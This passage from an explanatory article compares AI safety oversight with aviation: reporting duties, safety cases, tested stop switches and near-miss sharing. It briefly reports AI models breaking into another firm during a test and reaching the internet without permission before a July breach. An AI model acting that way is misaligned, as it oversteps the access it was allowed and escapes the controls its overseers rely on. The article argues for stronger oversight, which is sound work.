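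Cruise had to report the case whether or not it thought the case was worth publishing, but an AI company whose model breaks into another firm during a test may have no similar duty.

### What could be copied from aviation

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has called for AI to have safeguards like those in aviation. OpenAI accepts this as a goal but says it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

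The objection is a strong one. A new airliner resembles the last one in most ways, and its makers can test the parts separately and combine the results. Training an AI model produces a single network that nobody designed part by part, and a stronger model may behave in ways its predecessor never did. If a regulator demanded proof that a model would cause no more than one catastrophe in a billion hours, nobody could honestly supply it.

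But the objection applies to predicting what a model will do, and several of aviation's safeguards don't require such predictions. Without understanding the model, a company can test whether a stop switch works within 35 seconds, check whether two barriers share a password, and let an investigator interview whoever was on call. These steps take time and may embarrass the company, but they don't depend on how complex the next model is.

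Sharing near misses would probably be the easiest place to start. When TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974, another airline already knew about the misunderstanding that caused the crash. OpenAI's staff had seen models reach the internet without permission weeks before the July breach. With a reporting system like NASA's, every other company running similar tests could have heard about those earlier incidents in June.
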